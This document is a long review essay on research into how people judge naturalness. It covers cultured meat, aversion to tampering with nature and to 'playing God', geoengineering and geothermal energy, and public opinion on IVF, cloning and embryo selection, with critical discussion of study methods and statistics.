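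Participants did not think nature was better at everything. Although 97 per cent agreed that nature is wonderful and 90 per cent that natural foods are usually healthier than processed versions, only 25 per cent agreed that natural medicines are usually more effective. On average, they thought 61 per cent of deaths worldwide were natural, whereas the researchers put the figure at 92 per cent. The gap may partly reflect different definitions, because the researchers counted all deaths from disease as natural and some participants may not have counted, say, lung cancer from smoking.

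People with higher scores also cared more about having natural food (a correlation of 0.56). Such preferences appear early in life. The University of Edinburgh's *Natural foods appeal to children, study finds* describes a study in which researchers offered 137 children aged six to ten a choice of apples from a farm, a laboratory and a tree inside a laboratory. They found a bias toward natural food in children as well as adults.

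Rozin and colleagues thought that experience of a natural disaster might weaken the belief, and recruited participants from five states where disasters are common. Such experience made no detectable difference. The 120 people who had been through a disaster since 2000, or had a friend or relative who had, averaged 0.69, compared with 0.64 for everyone else. The 59 who had experienced one themselves averaged 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the rest.

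With samples of this size, a large drop is unlikely, but the researchers could have missed a drop of about a tenth of a point. They also surveyed people only once, so those who lived through a disaster may have started with a stronger belief. Disasters are also poor evidence about products such as food and vitamins, so someone could lose a house to a flood and still reasonably think that natural food is healthier.

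### Cultured meat

Cultured meat is a new technology that people often judge by its naturalness. Producers grow it from an animal's muscle cells, so they don't have to slaughter the animal. Siegrist and Hartmann (2020), in *Perceived naturalness, disgust, trust and food neophobia*, surveyed 6,128 people in ten countries. They told all participants that cultured meat tasted much like ordinary meat, was better for the environment and caused less animal suffering. Participants then rated it on scales from 0 to 100.

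The average naturalness rating for cultured meat was 44 or lower in every country. French participants gave it 27.0 for naturalness, 58.4 for disgust and 37.9 for willingness to eat it. Mexican participants gave it 39.6, 38.3 and 56.3. Across all ten countries, people who thought cultured meat was more natural were less disgusted by it and more willing to eat it. Naturalness and disgust, together with trust in the food industry and two personality measures, explained 53 per cent of the variation in willingness. A survey like this can't show which reaction came first, and people who find cultured meat disgusting for some other reason may then call it unnatural.

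Other results raise doubts about how much naturalness matters. *Willingness to consume cultured meat* (Yu et al., 2025) combined the results of 48 articles and found that willingness was most closely related to perceptions of ethicality, disgust, taste and safety. Naturalness was not among them, though it could still have an indirect effect if cultured meat disgusts people because it seems unnatural.

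A 2019 study by Wilks and colleagues found that a general preference for naturalness did not help to predict acceptance of cultured meat. Siegrist and Hartmann dismiss the study because it did not measure how natural people thought cultured meat was. The finding is still relevant, because if people reject cultured meat for being unnatural, those who care most about naturalness should be the most opposed.

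Faunalytics' *Would You Eat Cultured Meat?* describes a survey of 862 US adults, who felt more negative about cultured meat the more unnatural they considered it. Yet the step in the production process they rated least natural was grinding the meat for patties, which butchers also do to ordinary beef.

Cultured meat can also seem worse because people compare it with a different baseline. FoodNavigator's *If it’s natural, it’s good…but what's natural?* (2017) reports Siegrist and Sütterlin's suggestion that people may accept the health risk of traditional meat as part of the status quo but see an equal risk from cultured meat as an additional threat.

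Experiments that change only a product's description come closer to showing cause and effect. Food Ingredients First reports one with 1,662 consumers in the US and Germany. People would pay up to $1.97 more in the US and €0.78 more in Germany when the label suggested naturalness than when it said "lab-grown". Some of that difference may come from dislike of the word "lab" rather than attraction to naturalness.

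Bryant, Anderson and colleagues (*Strategies for overcoming aversion to unnaturalness*, 2019) gave 1,185 US adults one of four messages about cultured meat, which they called "clean meat". One message argued that clean meat was natural, another that conventional meat was unnatural, and a third that naturalness doesn't make food good. The control message listed benefits without mentioning naturalness. Only the message that conventional meat was unnatural raised acceptance, and only on some measures. The message that naturalness doesn't make food good produced lower acceptance than the control on some measures.

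The successful message described antibiotics, faeces and radiation, so it may have worked by making ordinary meat seem dangerous or disgusting. The argument against valuing naturalness was at a disadvantage because it opened by suggesting that readers might consider clean meat unnatural, and it gave fewer specific benefits than the control message. Meier, Dillard and colleagues used a similar argument to reduce the preference for natural drugs, telling people that both natural and synthetic drugs can be good or bad depending on the context.

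The link with naturalness may also vary between countries. Hibino (2026), in *Perceptions of cell-cultured “meat” embedded in the cultural context*, surveyed 600 people in Japan and 600 in the UK. About 22 per cent of the Japanese and 54 per cent of the British respondents said they would probably or definitely try cultured meat. Hibino cites earlier Japanese research that found no linear relationship between accepting cultured meat and considering it unnatural. In the new survey, a small group of Japanese respondents were strongly interested in trying it and saw life and non-life as continuously connected. They also tended to associate meat with receiving an animal's life.

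## Perceived interference: tampering with nature and playing God

People who prefer natural vitamins or dislike cultured meat are reacting to a product's history. Critics of technologies such as nuclear power and cloning sometimes object more broadly to the act itself, as interference with something people should leave alone.

To measure this reaction, some psychologists ask people whether an activity tampers with nature, meaning that it interferes with natural processes in a way it should not. Others ask whether it amounts to playing God. In most studies, both perceptions predict fear or disapproval, but researchers have found it much harder to show that they cause the disapproval.

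### Nuclear risk

Interest in tampering grew out of attempts to explain why the public feared nuclear power so much. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues proposed that how risky a hazard seems depends largely on how new it is and how much dread it inspires. Nuclear power scored high on both. Their account became known as the psychometric model.

In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues that the model explains much less than it appears to. Its creators averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before analysing them, which hides most of the disagreement between individuals. When researchers analyse individual ratings, the model explains about 20 per cent of the variation, not 60 per cent or more.

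Sjöberg thought the model lacked a measure of whether people considered a hazard unnatural, and in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) he reported that adding one improved it considerably. That same year he published two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and the other about the risk of another disaster like Chernobyl. Both covered the general public, and one also covered politicians who worked on environmental issues. Ratings of tampering with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the older dimensions did. When he entered everything into one regression, the older dimensions lost most or all of their predictive power.

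To see what "absorbed" means here, suppose that perceived nuclear risk has a correlation of 0.60 with tampering and 0.40 with dread, and that tampering and dread have a correlation of 0.65 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) On its own, dread looks like a decent predictor. But a regression asks how strongly dread is related to perceived risk among people who give the same answer about tampering. With two standardised predictors, the coefficient for dread is:

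(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.65²) ≈ 0.02

The coefficient for tampering is 0.59, almost the same as its original correlation. Dread has lost nearly all its predictive power because most people who dread nuclear power also think it tampers with nature.

That wouldn't prove that dread is unimportant. The numbers would look the same if dread led people to see nuclear power as tampering, which made it seem riskier. They could also look the same if the tampering questions were just a more accurate measure of a general dislike of nuclear power.

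Sjöberg criticizes users of the psychometric model for treating correlations as evidence of causation. He thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk. The perception of tampering could be too, since someone who already believes nuclear waste is dangerous has a good reason to say that burying it interferes with nature.

Some critics argued that a correlation between predictors like these and perceived risk is unsurprising because they overlap in meaning. Sjöberg (2004) rejects this argument in *Explaining Individual Risk Perception*, but tampering plays a smaller role in his own results. He analysed a survey of 2,523 people in municipalities debating whether to accept a nuclear waste site. The main predictors were how risky people considered radiation, their attitude to nuclear power, how severe they thought an accident would be, and whether they tended to rate all risks as high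 or low. Together these explained about 65 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. A simplified model supported interference with nature as a predictor only "to some extent".

An earlier version of that analysis, *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (Sjoberg, 1996), raises a different problem for the idea that people fear nuclear waste because it is unnatural. Sjoberg measured fear of radiation by asking about natural background radiation, and this fear helped predict the perceived risk of nuclear waste. If unnaturalness were the main concern, worry about a natural source should not be such a useful predictor. Yet Sjoberg also attributes most opposition to nuclear waste sites to the hazard being "unnatural". These findings could both be right, because a person may oppose a site for reasons other than its risk.

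Sjöberg also found that people's attitudes to a technology depend on whether they think it is replaceable. In 1864, a train crash at Sandsjö killed seven people weeks after Sweden's main line between Stockholm and Malmö opened. Newspapers argued for months about who was to blame, but nobody seems to have demanded an end to railways. Sjöberg suggests this was because there was no good alternative. In two later studies, replaceability helped to explain attitudes to most technologies, although perceived risk or benefit mattered more. People considered genetic engineering easy to replace, so some who object to tampering with nature may mean that it is unnecessary, and might accept it if they saw no other way to get the benefit.

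### Measuring aversion to tampering

Sjöberg's questions were about particular hazards. Raimi, Wolske and colleagues (2020), in *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, wanted to measure how uncomfortable a person is with altering nature in general. Over four studies they developed a short scale and found six technologies that the public regards as tampering:

- cloning
- gene therapy
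- genetically modified organisms
- nanoparticles
- pesticides
- geoengineering

People with higher scores were more opposed to these activities. The scale also predicted donations to a cause that opposed tampering, so it is related to behavior as well as stated opinions.

The list is varied. Pesticides have been used for generations and can kill wildlife, whereas gene therapy treats sick people. A general aversion that predicts opposition to both is more interesting than one that predicts opposition only to pesticides, because environmental damage can't easily explain opposition to both. However, Raimi and colleagues also found that scores were related to trust in technology, the preference for natural products, environmental values, disgust sensitivity and aversion to playing God, any of which could account for part of the opposition.

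Researchers also disagree about what "tampering" covers. In their review *Tampering with Nature*, Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2021) found very little systematic research on the concept, no clear definition and no consistent measure, although perceived tampering was a strong predictor of how people judged various technologies, and sometimes the strongest. Researchers often used "tampering" and "naturalness" interchangeably.

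Hoogendoorn and colleagues suggest that tampering is related to naturalness, morality and controllability, which correspond to different complaints. One person may think that a modified crop is artificial, another that creating it was wrong, and a third that nobody could stop it from spreading. All three might give the crop the same tampering score, but only the third is making a prediction that evidence about the crop could disprove.

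*How beliefs about tampering with nature influence support for enhanced geothermal systems* (Cousse, McComas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from the review of tampering as a belief that humans influence nature "in a negative manner" through technology or behaviour. This definition makes it hard to use tampering to explain disapproval. If believing that pesticides tamper with nature includes believing that they affect it badly, the belief will predict disapproval of pesticides almost automatically.

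### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means intervening in the climate on a large scale to limit global warming. Some methods would reflect sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Others would remove carbon dioxide from the air, with machines or by planting forests.

People often bring up nature without prompting. In the citizen workshops described in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, naturalness was the only theme that came up for every geoengineering option. Participants reacted completely differently to options for cutting emissions, such as wave and solar power.

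People also distinguish between methods of removing carbon dioxide. *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering* describes research by Wolske and colleagues, who found that people supported planting forests more than capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air, and thought that forests involved less tampering with nature. The paper's review of earlier work adds that people often combine the objection about nature with a practical one, that geoengineering doesn't deal with the emissions that cause climate change.

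*Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in a much larger survey of 30,284 people in 30 countries. Each person answered questions about one of three groups of methods, and the researchers avoided describing any method as more or less natural. People saw the greatest benefits in methods based on ecosystems, such as planting forests, followed by engineered ways of removing carbon dioxide, and then reflecting sunlight. They also thought the ecosystem methods carried lower risks overall.

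Baum and colleagues suggest that people may consider methods that seem more natural to be less risky. Familiarity is just as plausible an explanation. Of the ten methods in the survey, planting forests was the only one that participants said they knew much about, while the sunlight methods were among the least familiar. Planting a forest is also easier to reverse than putting a layer of particles in the atmosphere, although people may not have had this in mind.

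People in the Global North worried more that reflecting sunlight would have unintended effects or threaten humans and nature, while those in the Global South worried more that it would distribute risks unfairly between rich and poor countries and weaken efforts to cut emissions. People in the Global South also saw greater benefits in all three groups of methods. Their youth, sense of urgency about climate change and vulnerability to it helped explain their greater support, especially for reflecting sunlight. So even if people everywhere dislike tampering with the climate, they seem to weigh that dislike against how badly they need a solution.

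Opinion also varies within Europe. In *Social attitudes towards climate interventions*, Sovacool, Fritz and colleagues combined the survey results for five European countries with ten focus groups. They note that Austrians have been particularly sceptical of both removing carbon dioxide and reflecting sunlight. The survey included questions on aversion to tampering, but the researchers call their results mainly descriptive and did not design the study to test whether this aversion causes opposition.

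One focus group participant quoted in *'It's just a Band-Aid!'* reasoned, "We're talking about nature, so the consequences for biodiversity are unpredictable." For this person, interfering with nature is a problem because nobody knows what will happen. This reasoning is close to Lombrozo's suggestion that a rule against tampering suits complicated systems, and the climate is such a system.

### Deep geothermal energy

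Deep geothermal energy is a useful comparison because it provides low-carbon power but is fairly invasive. In the method that Cousse and colleagues studied, engineers drill three to five kilometres down, force water into hot rock to open it up, and bring the heated water to the surface. This can cause earthquakes. The researchers surveyed 1,003 people in the United States and 1,028 in Switzerland, after giving them a page on how the process works and its main risks and benefits.

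Participants rated from 1 to 7 how unnatural, how contrary to nature and how disturbing to the order of nature they considered geothermal technology. Averages on the three questions were close to the midpoint, ranging from 3.98 to 4.26 among Americans and from 3.77 to 4.04 among the Swiss. Participants thought that pesticides and genetically modified organisms involved more tampering. On the whole, they felt positive about having a geothermal project near their home, with an average of 4.85 out of 7.

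People who saw the technology as tampering with nature felt less positive about it in both countries. When Cousse and colleagues controlled for other beliefs, including perceived risks and benefits, trust in industry and government, and support for renewable energy, this relationship fell to near zero in the US (a standardised coefficient of −0.02) and was small in Switzerland (−0.13). Perceived risks and benefits had much larger coefficients, at 0.36 and 0.35. Adding tampering and a similar measure for human-caused earthquakes to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 51.4 to 51.5 per cent in the US and from 48.9 to 49.9 per cent in Switzerland.

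Tampering predicted much less once the other beliefs were included, which looks like the reverse of Sjöberg's result. But Sjöberg predicted perceived risk, whereas Cousse and colleagues predicted support and used perceived risk as one of the predictors. If people support a project less because seeing it as tampering makes it seem riskier, controlling for risk hides that effect. The researchers also controlled for agreement that "Humans should not interfere with Earth's fundamental processes", which is nearly the same belief as the one they were testing. Their results therefore show that belief in tampering adds little to a prediction based on people's other opinions, but it might still have helped to form those opinions.

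It is unclear why the relationship lasted only in Switzerland, where people were slightly less likely to call the technology tampering. Two earlier Swiss projects had caused earthquakes that people could feel. Perhaps Swiss participants who saw geothermal drilling as interference were thinking of one of these earthquakes.

### Ratings of playing God

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* describes how critics of geoengineering also accuse its supporters of playing God. Sunstein had proposed that people follow a rule against playing God, and Waytz and Young tested in seven studies whether perceiving an act as playing God is associated with moral disapproval.

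In the first study, which found the correlation of −0.50 between playing God and acceptability, different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. But the researchers compared only 19 procedures, which makes the estimate very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.06 to −0.78. Sjöberg's warning about averages applies here too, since a correlation between procedures doesn't show how strongly the two judgments are related in one person's mind.

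The second study addressed this by asking 365 US residents to give both ratings for four practices. The more a person thought a practice involved playing God, the less acceptable that person found it. The correlations were:

- −0.45 for genetically modified organisms
- −0.43 for vaccinating children
- −0.25 for using drones in warfare
- −0.17 for technologies and energy sources that contribute to climate change

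These correlations correspond to between 3 and 20 per cent of the variation in acceptability. The result for drones suggests that playing God means more than tampering with nature, since drone warfare has little to do with nature. It is harder to explain why climate change had the weakest correlation, since altering the whole planet's climate is arguably the largest interference on the list. People may reserve the phrase for deliberate attempts to take control, whereas global warming is a side effect of activities such as burning petrol.

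The wording of the definition probably made all four correlations stronger. Waytz and Young defined playing God partly as interfering in matters regarded as beyond "the (appropriate) sphere of human influence". A participant who agrees that this describes vaccination has nearly said that vaccination is wrong before answering the question about morality.

### Spending on science

Waytz and Young then wrote a seven-item scale to measure aversion to playing God. It includes statements such as "Playing God is morally wrong" and "some domains should be governed by a non-human authority". Four of the items mention God and another mentions a higher power. The researchers used the scale to predict three decisions about money.

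In the first, 304 people made funding decisions for US government agencies. Those with a stronger aversion to playing God gave less to the National Science Foundation, which pays for scientific research (a standardised coefficient of −0.30). Their aversion had no significant relation to funding for six other agencies, so they were not simply opposed to government spending. Unexpectedly, they gave more to the Department of Defense (0.21) and slightly more to federal prisons (0.12). Differences in politics, religiosity and belief in God did not explain the result for science.

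Participants in the next two studies could donate small amounts of real money, and the relationships were weaker. In one study, 275 people divided a 30-cent bonus between stem cell research, a charity that works against gun violence, and themselves. More than half kept everything. People with more aversion to playing God gave less to stem cell research (−0.13) and more to the other charity (0.18). But 11 people had made unusually large donations, and removing them changed which results were statistically significant. Waytz and Young kept them in, and found the same pattern when they transformed the data to reduce the influence of large donations. Aversion did not reliably predict donations to stem cell research once the researchers controlled for political ideology.

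In the other study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two organisations that fight vitamin A deficiency. One promotes golden rice, which is genetically modified to supply the vitamin. The researchers told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. Even so, people with more aversion gave relatively less to the golden rice organisation, though the relationship was weak (−0.13) and corresponded to less than 2 per cent of the variation in donations. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God together. Waytz and Young reply that politics and religiosity can't be the explanation because neither was correlated with donations, and that belief in God did not predict donations beyond what aversion already predicted. Their reply is reasonable, but a relationship this small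 could easily appear or disappear by chance.

### New and established practices

The experiments on new procedures provide better evidence because Waytz and Young controlled what participants read. In the first experiment, people rated a new scientific procedure slightly less acceptable than a riskier established one. In the follow-up, about half the participants judged the scientific procedures and the rest judged two ways of sentencing drug offenders.

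| Average rating (1 to 7) | Established practice | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Science: playing God | 3.51 | 3.77 |
| Science: morally acceptable | 5.21 | 4.98 |
| Law: playing God | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| Law: morally acceptable | 4.70 | 4.96 |

Participants penalised the new practice in science by about a quarter of a point and favoured it in law by about the same amount. Waytz and Young think this is because people see human authority as normal in law but believe that higher, non-human forces govern the matters science deals with.

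The results don't establish a difference between science and law as a whole, because the researchers tested only one pair of practices from each. Many Americans may already have thought that existing drug sentences were unfair, which would make any new approach look like progress. The scientific procedures involved manipulating cellular processes in the human body, and participants had no obvious reason to be unhappy with the established one. They may also have had more doubts about a new medical procedure than about a new sentence, because new treatments sometimes have unexpected side effects.

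If aversion to playing God explained the penalty, we would expect people with the strongest aversion to show the largest penalty. But in the first experiment, scores on the aversion scale predicted lower acceptability equally well for the new and the established procedure (−0.48 for both). In the follow-up, the coefficients were −0.47 and −0.43. People with a stronger aversion were therefore more critical of both procedures, but their extra penalty for the new one was hardly larger than other people's. However, Waytz and Young report that ratings of playing God partly accounted for the penalty in the first experiment, though the evidence for this was weaker in the follow-up.

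### Remembering a time someone played God

The last study tested most directly for a causal effect. Waytz and Young reasoned that people condemn playing God partly because it seems unprecedented, so reminding them of an example should make them more accepting. They randomly assigned 890 US residents to write about a time they had played God, a time someone they knew had done so, or a time they had cooked a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 procedures from the first study.

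Both reminders raised acceptability slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The average was 4.06 for people who wrote about themselves, 4.04 for those who wrote about someone else and 3.82 for those who wrote about a meal. The researchers had preregistered two alternative predictions, and the results supported the one that either kind of reminder would work rather than the one that only thinking about oneself would.

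The plan also excluded anyone who could not think of an example, which is a problem because fewer people can remember playing God than cooking a meal. After the exclusions, 217 people remained in the first group, 208 in the second and 318 in the third. Even if the third group lost nobody, the other two together must have lost 147 of their 572 members, or about a quarter.

The people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Someone who thinks only a tyrant or a mad scientist could play God would struggle to find an example among friends, and might also disapprove more of cloning. Removing such people would raise average approval of cloning in the first two groups even if the writing task had no effect.

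The excluded participants would have had to average about 3.2, or 0.9 points below those who stayed, to bring the average of the two groups down to 3.82. That is a large gap, so the exclusions alone probably don't explain the whole result, but a smaller gap could explain a good part of it. Waytz and Young report additional analyses in which the uneven numbers did not account for the effect. The best check would be to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who wrote nothing.

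Even if the result were sound, the mechanism would be uncertain. The researchers did not ask participants afterwards how new the procedures seemed or how much they seemed to involve playing God. People who had just written about sparing garden bugs may have stopped thinking of "playing God" as an accusation, or may just have been in a better mood than those who had described making dinner.

### Religion, purity and the natural order

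Tampering, playing God, religiosity and concern for purity are easy to confuse because an objection to cloning could express any of them. But people can see an act as tampering with nature but not as playing God, or the reverse, as in the earlier examples of car exhaust and price-fixing.

Believers often scored higher on aversion to playing God, but Waytz and Young found no association between religiosity and this aversion in their pilot study or in the study of drones, vaccines and the other two practices. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* explains that people who say scientists are playing God usually mean it as a secular warning about arrogance, and that some theologians accept genetic engineering because they regard humans as co-creators. According to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, other critics use the phrase to mean just "unnatural".

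Purity is harder to separate from the naturalness and playing-God heuristics. Moral foundations theory treats purity, or sanctity, as one of a few basic kinds of moral concern. The moral code behind it concerns sin, the natural order, and protecting the soul or the world from degradation. Both heuristics overlap with the concern for the natural order. In their follow-up experiment, Waytz and Young asked participants whether the world has a natural order that people ought to respect, and the answers supported their idea that aversion to playing God is rooted in this belief.

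But purity also covers acts that have nothing to do with interference or power. A person might feel that someone who gets drunk at a funeral has degraded himself, but nobody would call that tampering with nature. The drone and price-fixing examples suggest that people can also object to somebody having too much control without finding anything impure.

Evidence on how much the concerns overlap is limited. Raimi and colleagues found that aversion to tampering is related to purity values, disgust sensitivity and aversion to playing God, so the scales measure some of the same thing. Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God isn't just a by-product of a particular set of moral foundations, because it has no consistent relationship with political ideology. This argument is indirect, and a stronger test would measure purity, religiosity and both aversions in the same people, then check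 whether each still predicts their judgments of new technologies when the others are held constant.

### The reasons people give

People often point to consequences when researchers ask them to explain an objection. According to *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application*, people who accuse synthetic biologists of playing God often cite specific risks when pressed. *Genetically engineered heat-resistant coral* reports a similar pattern in a survey about modifying coral to survive warmer seas. About 14 per cent of the sample (157 people) gave negative reasons, and most of these concerned possible harm. One participant worried that the coral might kill the marine life that ate it.

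People who give such answers may feel that an act is wrong and then look for a risk to justify the feeling, or they may be worried about the risk all along and use "playing God" as a convenient phrase for it. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument* leaves this question open. The experiments on new procedures offer a little support for the first explanation, because people still preferred the established procedure after being told that the new one was less risky. But the preference was so slight that it could have come from a minority who didn't believe the description.

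### Other countries and religions

Waytz and Young studied only people living in the United States, and they leave open whether their findings apply to people outside the Jewish and Christian traditions. Religious teachings suggest the answer may vary. A strict reading of tawhid, the Islamic belief in the oneness of God, would forbid humans to take on God's role, but Sufism allows people to acquire divine traits so that God can act through them. Some scholars think cloning raises fewer worries in Hinduism and Buddhism because it fits with reincarnation, although beliefs in both religions about creating and destroying life complicate this.

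Jewish and Christian traditions can also favour intervention. *Outer Limits of Biotechnologies* argues from the Bible and the Talmud that God directs people to study nature and wisely apply what they learn, and that playing God can therefore be an ethical principle. But a religion's teachings are only a rough guide to how its followers react to a new technology.

The more recent surveys cover many more countries, but they concern geothermal energy and geoengineering and measure perceived tampering with nature or general support. They therefore don't show whether people outside the United States would also judge a new scientific procedure more harshly if they saw it as playing God.

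## Judgments of reproduction, gene editing and longer life

Sunstein's main example of a rule against playing God was human cloning. Polling organisations have asked Americans about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) since the 1970s and about cloning since the 1990s. About four in five Americans consider IVF morally acceptable, while fewer than one in ten say the same of cloning a human, although both would begin with an embryo made in a laboratory. If people condemn cloning because it is unnatural, their acceptance of IVF needs an explanation.

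### In vitro fertilisation

Gallup interviewed 2,684 US adults within two weeks of the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in July 1978. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93 per cent had heard about the birth, 60 per cent favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it. Asked whether they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, 53 per cent said yes and 36 per cent said no.

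The poll results don't establish how many opponents objected to IVF because it seemed unnatural, since the question supplied that reason. Interviewers asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help childless couples. Doctors were still debating whether IVF could produce a normal baby, and people who opposed it because of that doubt had no better option than "not natural".

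People now disagree about what the episode shows. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* presents IVF as an example of how fears of new medical technology can fade, though it also notes that hostile media coverage misrepresented public opinion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the first reaction was largely joy, and that some people are rewriting this history in response to public opposition to cloning and "designer babies". The American figures favour the second account, because they show that the critics who accused doctors of playing God in 1978 were a minority from the start.

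That minority has since shrunk. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) found that 12 per cent considered IVF morally wrong, 33 per cent considered it acceptable and 46 per cent said it was not a moral issue. In a 2024 Gallup poll, reported by the newspaper Illinois Baptist, 82 per cent considered it acceptable and 10 per cent wrong. Even among weekly churchgoers, 63 per cent approved. These questions differ from the one asked in 1978, so the size of the change is uncertain.

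The remaining objection to IVF is mostly to destroying the frozen embryos it leaves behind. Gallup reports that 49 per cent of Americans call this acceptable and 43 per cent call it wrong. A person can object to destroying embryos without thinking IVF is unnatural.

### Human cloning

American opinion on human cloning has barely changed. In 1997, after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, 88 per cent of Americans said that cloning humans would be morally wrong. In 2026 the figure was 86 per cent. The table shows the share who called each kind of cloning morally acceptable in selected years of Gallup's series.

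| Year | Cloning humans | Cloning animals |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 31% |
| 2010 | 9% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 40% |
| 2023 | 12% | 34% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 27% |

Acceptance of both animal and human cloning rose slowly until 2018 and then fell. The latest figure for animal cloning is a record low, but Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* also reports record lows for birth control and gambling in the same poll. The recent drop may therefore reflect a general change in moral attitudes more than a change in views on cloning.

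Jones and Carroll, in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, report why people in a February 2001 Time/CNN poll thought cloning humans was a bad idea. About a third of those who thought so cited their religious beliefs, 22 per cent said that cloning interferes with individuality, 22 per cent that people could use it for questionable purposes, and 14 per cent that the technology is dangerous. None of these reasons is unnaturalness, although some people who cited religion may have had something similar in mind. In the same poll, almost seven in ten agreed that cloning humans was against God's will. Many people will evidently endorse a religious objection when an interviewer reads it out, even if they wouldn't give it as their main reason.

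Religion made little difference to Americans' views on human cloning, which more than 80 per cent of both religious and non-religious people opposed. Animal cloning divided them much more. A majority of people for whom religion was "not very important" would allow it, compared with 22 per cent of those for whom it was "very important". So believers who cite religion as their reason for opposing human cloning might well have opposed it anyway.

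The naturalness heuristic also doesn't easily explain why people judge human and animal cloning differently. Cloning a sheep is about as artificial as cloning a person, yet three times as many Americans accept animal cloning as accept human cloning. In her essay for Nautilus, Lombrozo suggests this may be because most people don't like to think of themselves as just another organism, and cloning people would mean treating the processes that make us human as open to the same scientific methods that help us grow corn.

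Her evidence comes from studies she ran with Sara Gottlieb. People accepted that science might one day fully explain depth perception but were less comfortable with a complete explanation of romantic love or altruism. They resisted such explanations most for traits they thought made humans exceptional. The studies were about explaining people rather than making them, so they support the idea only indirectly, but the idea fits the worry about individuality.

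### Why cloning did not follow IVF

Familiarity can't be the main explanation for the difference, because IVF had majority support when there was only one IVF baby in the world. It could still explain why support grew afterwards, since many people now know a family that has used IVF. But cloned animals have existed since the 1990s, and Americans are no more willing to accept them than they were in 2001. Knowing that a technology exists may do little to increase support if people never meet anyone it has helped.

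In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about editing embryos' genes to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. Among those more familiar with the idea, 43 per cent thought its widespread use would be good for society and 31 per cent thought it would be bad. Among those who had heard nothing about it, the figures were 23 and 28 per cent. The more familiar group had a larger share of supporters and no smaller a share of opponents, as far fewer of its members were unsure (26 per cent against 49). People who had read about gene editing may already have liked science more.

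A visible benefit seems to matter more, but it isn't always enough to win approval either. Cloning could in principle give infertile couples a child, as IVF does, but only 20 per cent of Americans in the Time/CNN poll thought that this would justify it. By 2001 many of those couples could use IVF instead, which fits Sjöberg's finding that attitudes to a technology depend partly on whether people think something else could replace it. Only 28 per cent thought that cloning would be justified to produce copies of people whose vital organs could save lives, although that proposal raises problems of its own.

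Support for cloning was much higher when no cloned person would result, although the technique would be unnatural in either case. In November 2001, 54 per cent supported cloning for medical research that might find treatments for disease, while 88 per cent opposed cloning to produce a baby.

Remaining safety risk is the hardest explanation to assess. The birth of healthy IVF babies resolved the safety question doctors raised in 1978, but there is no known healthy cloned child to provide similar evidence. Only 14 per cent of opponents gave danger as their reason in 2001, so proof of safety might not change many minds directly. It could still do so indirectly, if people find their other objections less convincing once they stop worrying about the child.

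Support for IVF and cloning differed widely from the start, so the main cause is probably a difference people could already see then. IVF gives a couple a genetically new child, whereas a clone copies an existing person. Familiarity, benefits and safety help explain why support for IVF kept growing.

### Choosing between embryos

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. Some companies now offer polygenic testing, which adds up the effects of many genes to estimate each embryo's chance of developing a condition such as heart disease, and sometimes its likely height or intelligence. Choosing an embryo this way doesn't alter it, so selection is arguably less of an interference than editing.

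Americans seem to object less to polygenic testing than to editing embryos. The Progress Educational Trust describes a survey published in 2023 in which 58 per cent had no moral objection to polygenic testing and 41 per cent had none to editing embryos. But editing can damage an embryo or introduce unintended changes, so this comparison doesn't separate objections to interference from concerns about risk.

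People care a good deal about what embryo screening is for. In a 2024 survey led by Harvard Medical School researchers, three in four US adults supported screening for health conditions, compared with about a third for other traits. These opinions were not very firm, as approval was 28 points lower when participants first saw a list of possible concerns (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals mixed public opinion on polygenic embryo screening for IVF*, 2024).

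Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (2026), tested whether people still distinguish medical from non-medical traits when they make an actual choice. They asked 735 Americans whether they would test their embryos for four attributes. Another 732 saw test results for pairs of embryos and had to choose between them. The table's figures come from the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026). The last column shows how much less often people picked an embryo with an above-average chance of the attribute than one with an average chance.

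| Attribute | Would test for it | Reduction in choosing the embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were slightly more willing to test for the two medical conditions (67 per cent) than for the two other traits (about 61 per cent). The order reversed when they chose between embryos, with average reductions of about 30 points for the medical conditions and 34 for the other traits. A similar study of 623 adults in China produced the same pattern.

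Awad explains this as deliberate ignorance, in which people are uneasy about asking for the information but use it once they have it. The forced choice probably also contributed, because even a person with only a slight preference had to pick one option, as with the natural and synthetic drugs. With only two attributes in each category, the averages are weak evidence about medical traits in general. Willingness to test differed by 24 points between heart disease and vision impairment, far more than it did between the categories.

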